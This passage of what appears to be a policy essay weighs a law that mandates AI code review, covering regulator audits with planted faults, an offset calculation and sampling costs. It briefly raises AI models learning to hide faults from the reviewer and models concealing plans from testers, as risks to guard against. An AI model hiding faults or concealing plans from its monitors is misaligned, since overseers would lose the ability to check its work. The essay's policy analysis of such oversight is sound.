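| The law preserves an obsolete method | A company may switch to any method that catches at least as many faults, and the law expires after three years unless legislators renew it |
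| The regulator loses its skills | Its staff review a random sample of changes without seeing the AI's comments |
| The maker leaves safety to the adapter | The maker publishes a general miss rate, and the adapter tests the reviewer on its own code |
| Compliance excuses carelessness | Courts may treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as a full defence |
| AI models learn to hide faults | Nobody pays a fine for faults the reviewer finds, and developers can't train the model that writes the code to satisfy the reviewer |

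Under the second provision, the regulator measures the offset directly. Suppose it plants 200 faults before the law takes effect, and the engineers catch 120. The AI reviewer catches half of what they miss, so the total should rise to 160 if the engineers stay as careful. A year later, the engineers catch only 100 of another 200 faults and the reviewer catches 50 of the rest, for a total of 150. The law has added 30 instead of 40, an offset of 25%. If the total fell to 120, the benefit would be gone, and the company would have to put more people on review.

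One such test is too small to reveal a modest loss of care. If a test with 200 faults measures a rate of 75%, the true rate could easily be 69% or 81%. Combining the results of ten similar companies would narrow the uncertainty to about two percentage points either way, which is enough to judge the law as a whole but not to compare one company with another.

The rule would be expensive. Ten companies would need 8,000 planted faults a year, and if each took two hours to write, the regulator would need about nine full-time engineers just to write them. It could have an AI write them instead, but AI reviewers might find AI-written faults unusually easy to spot. Under the ban on training against the reviewer, developers would also lose a cheap way to teach their models to write better code.

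The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. Regulators can copy thousands of bugs from past software failures, but they have no such collection of dangerous capabilities or of plans that a model has successfully concealed, so a rule for those dangers couldn't rely on a measured miss rate. It could still require developers to disclose which tests they ran and what those tests could not rule out, without declaring that anyone had passed.
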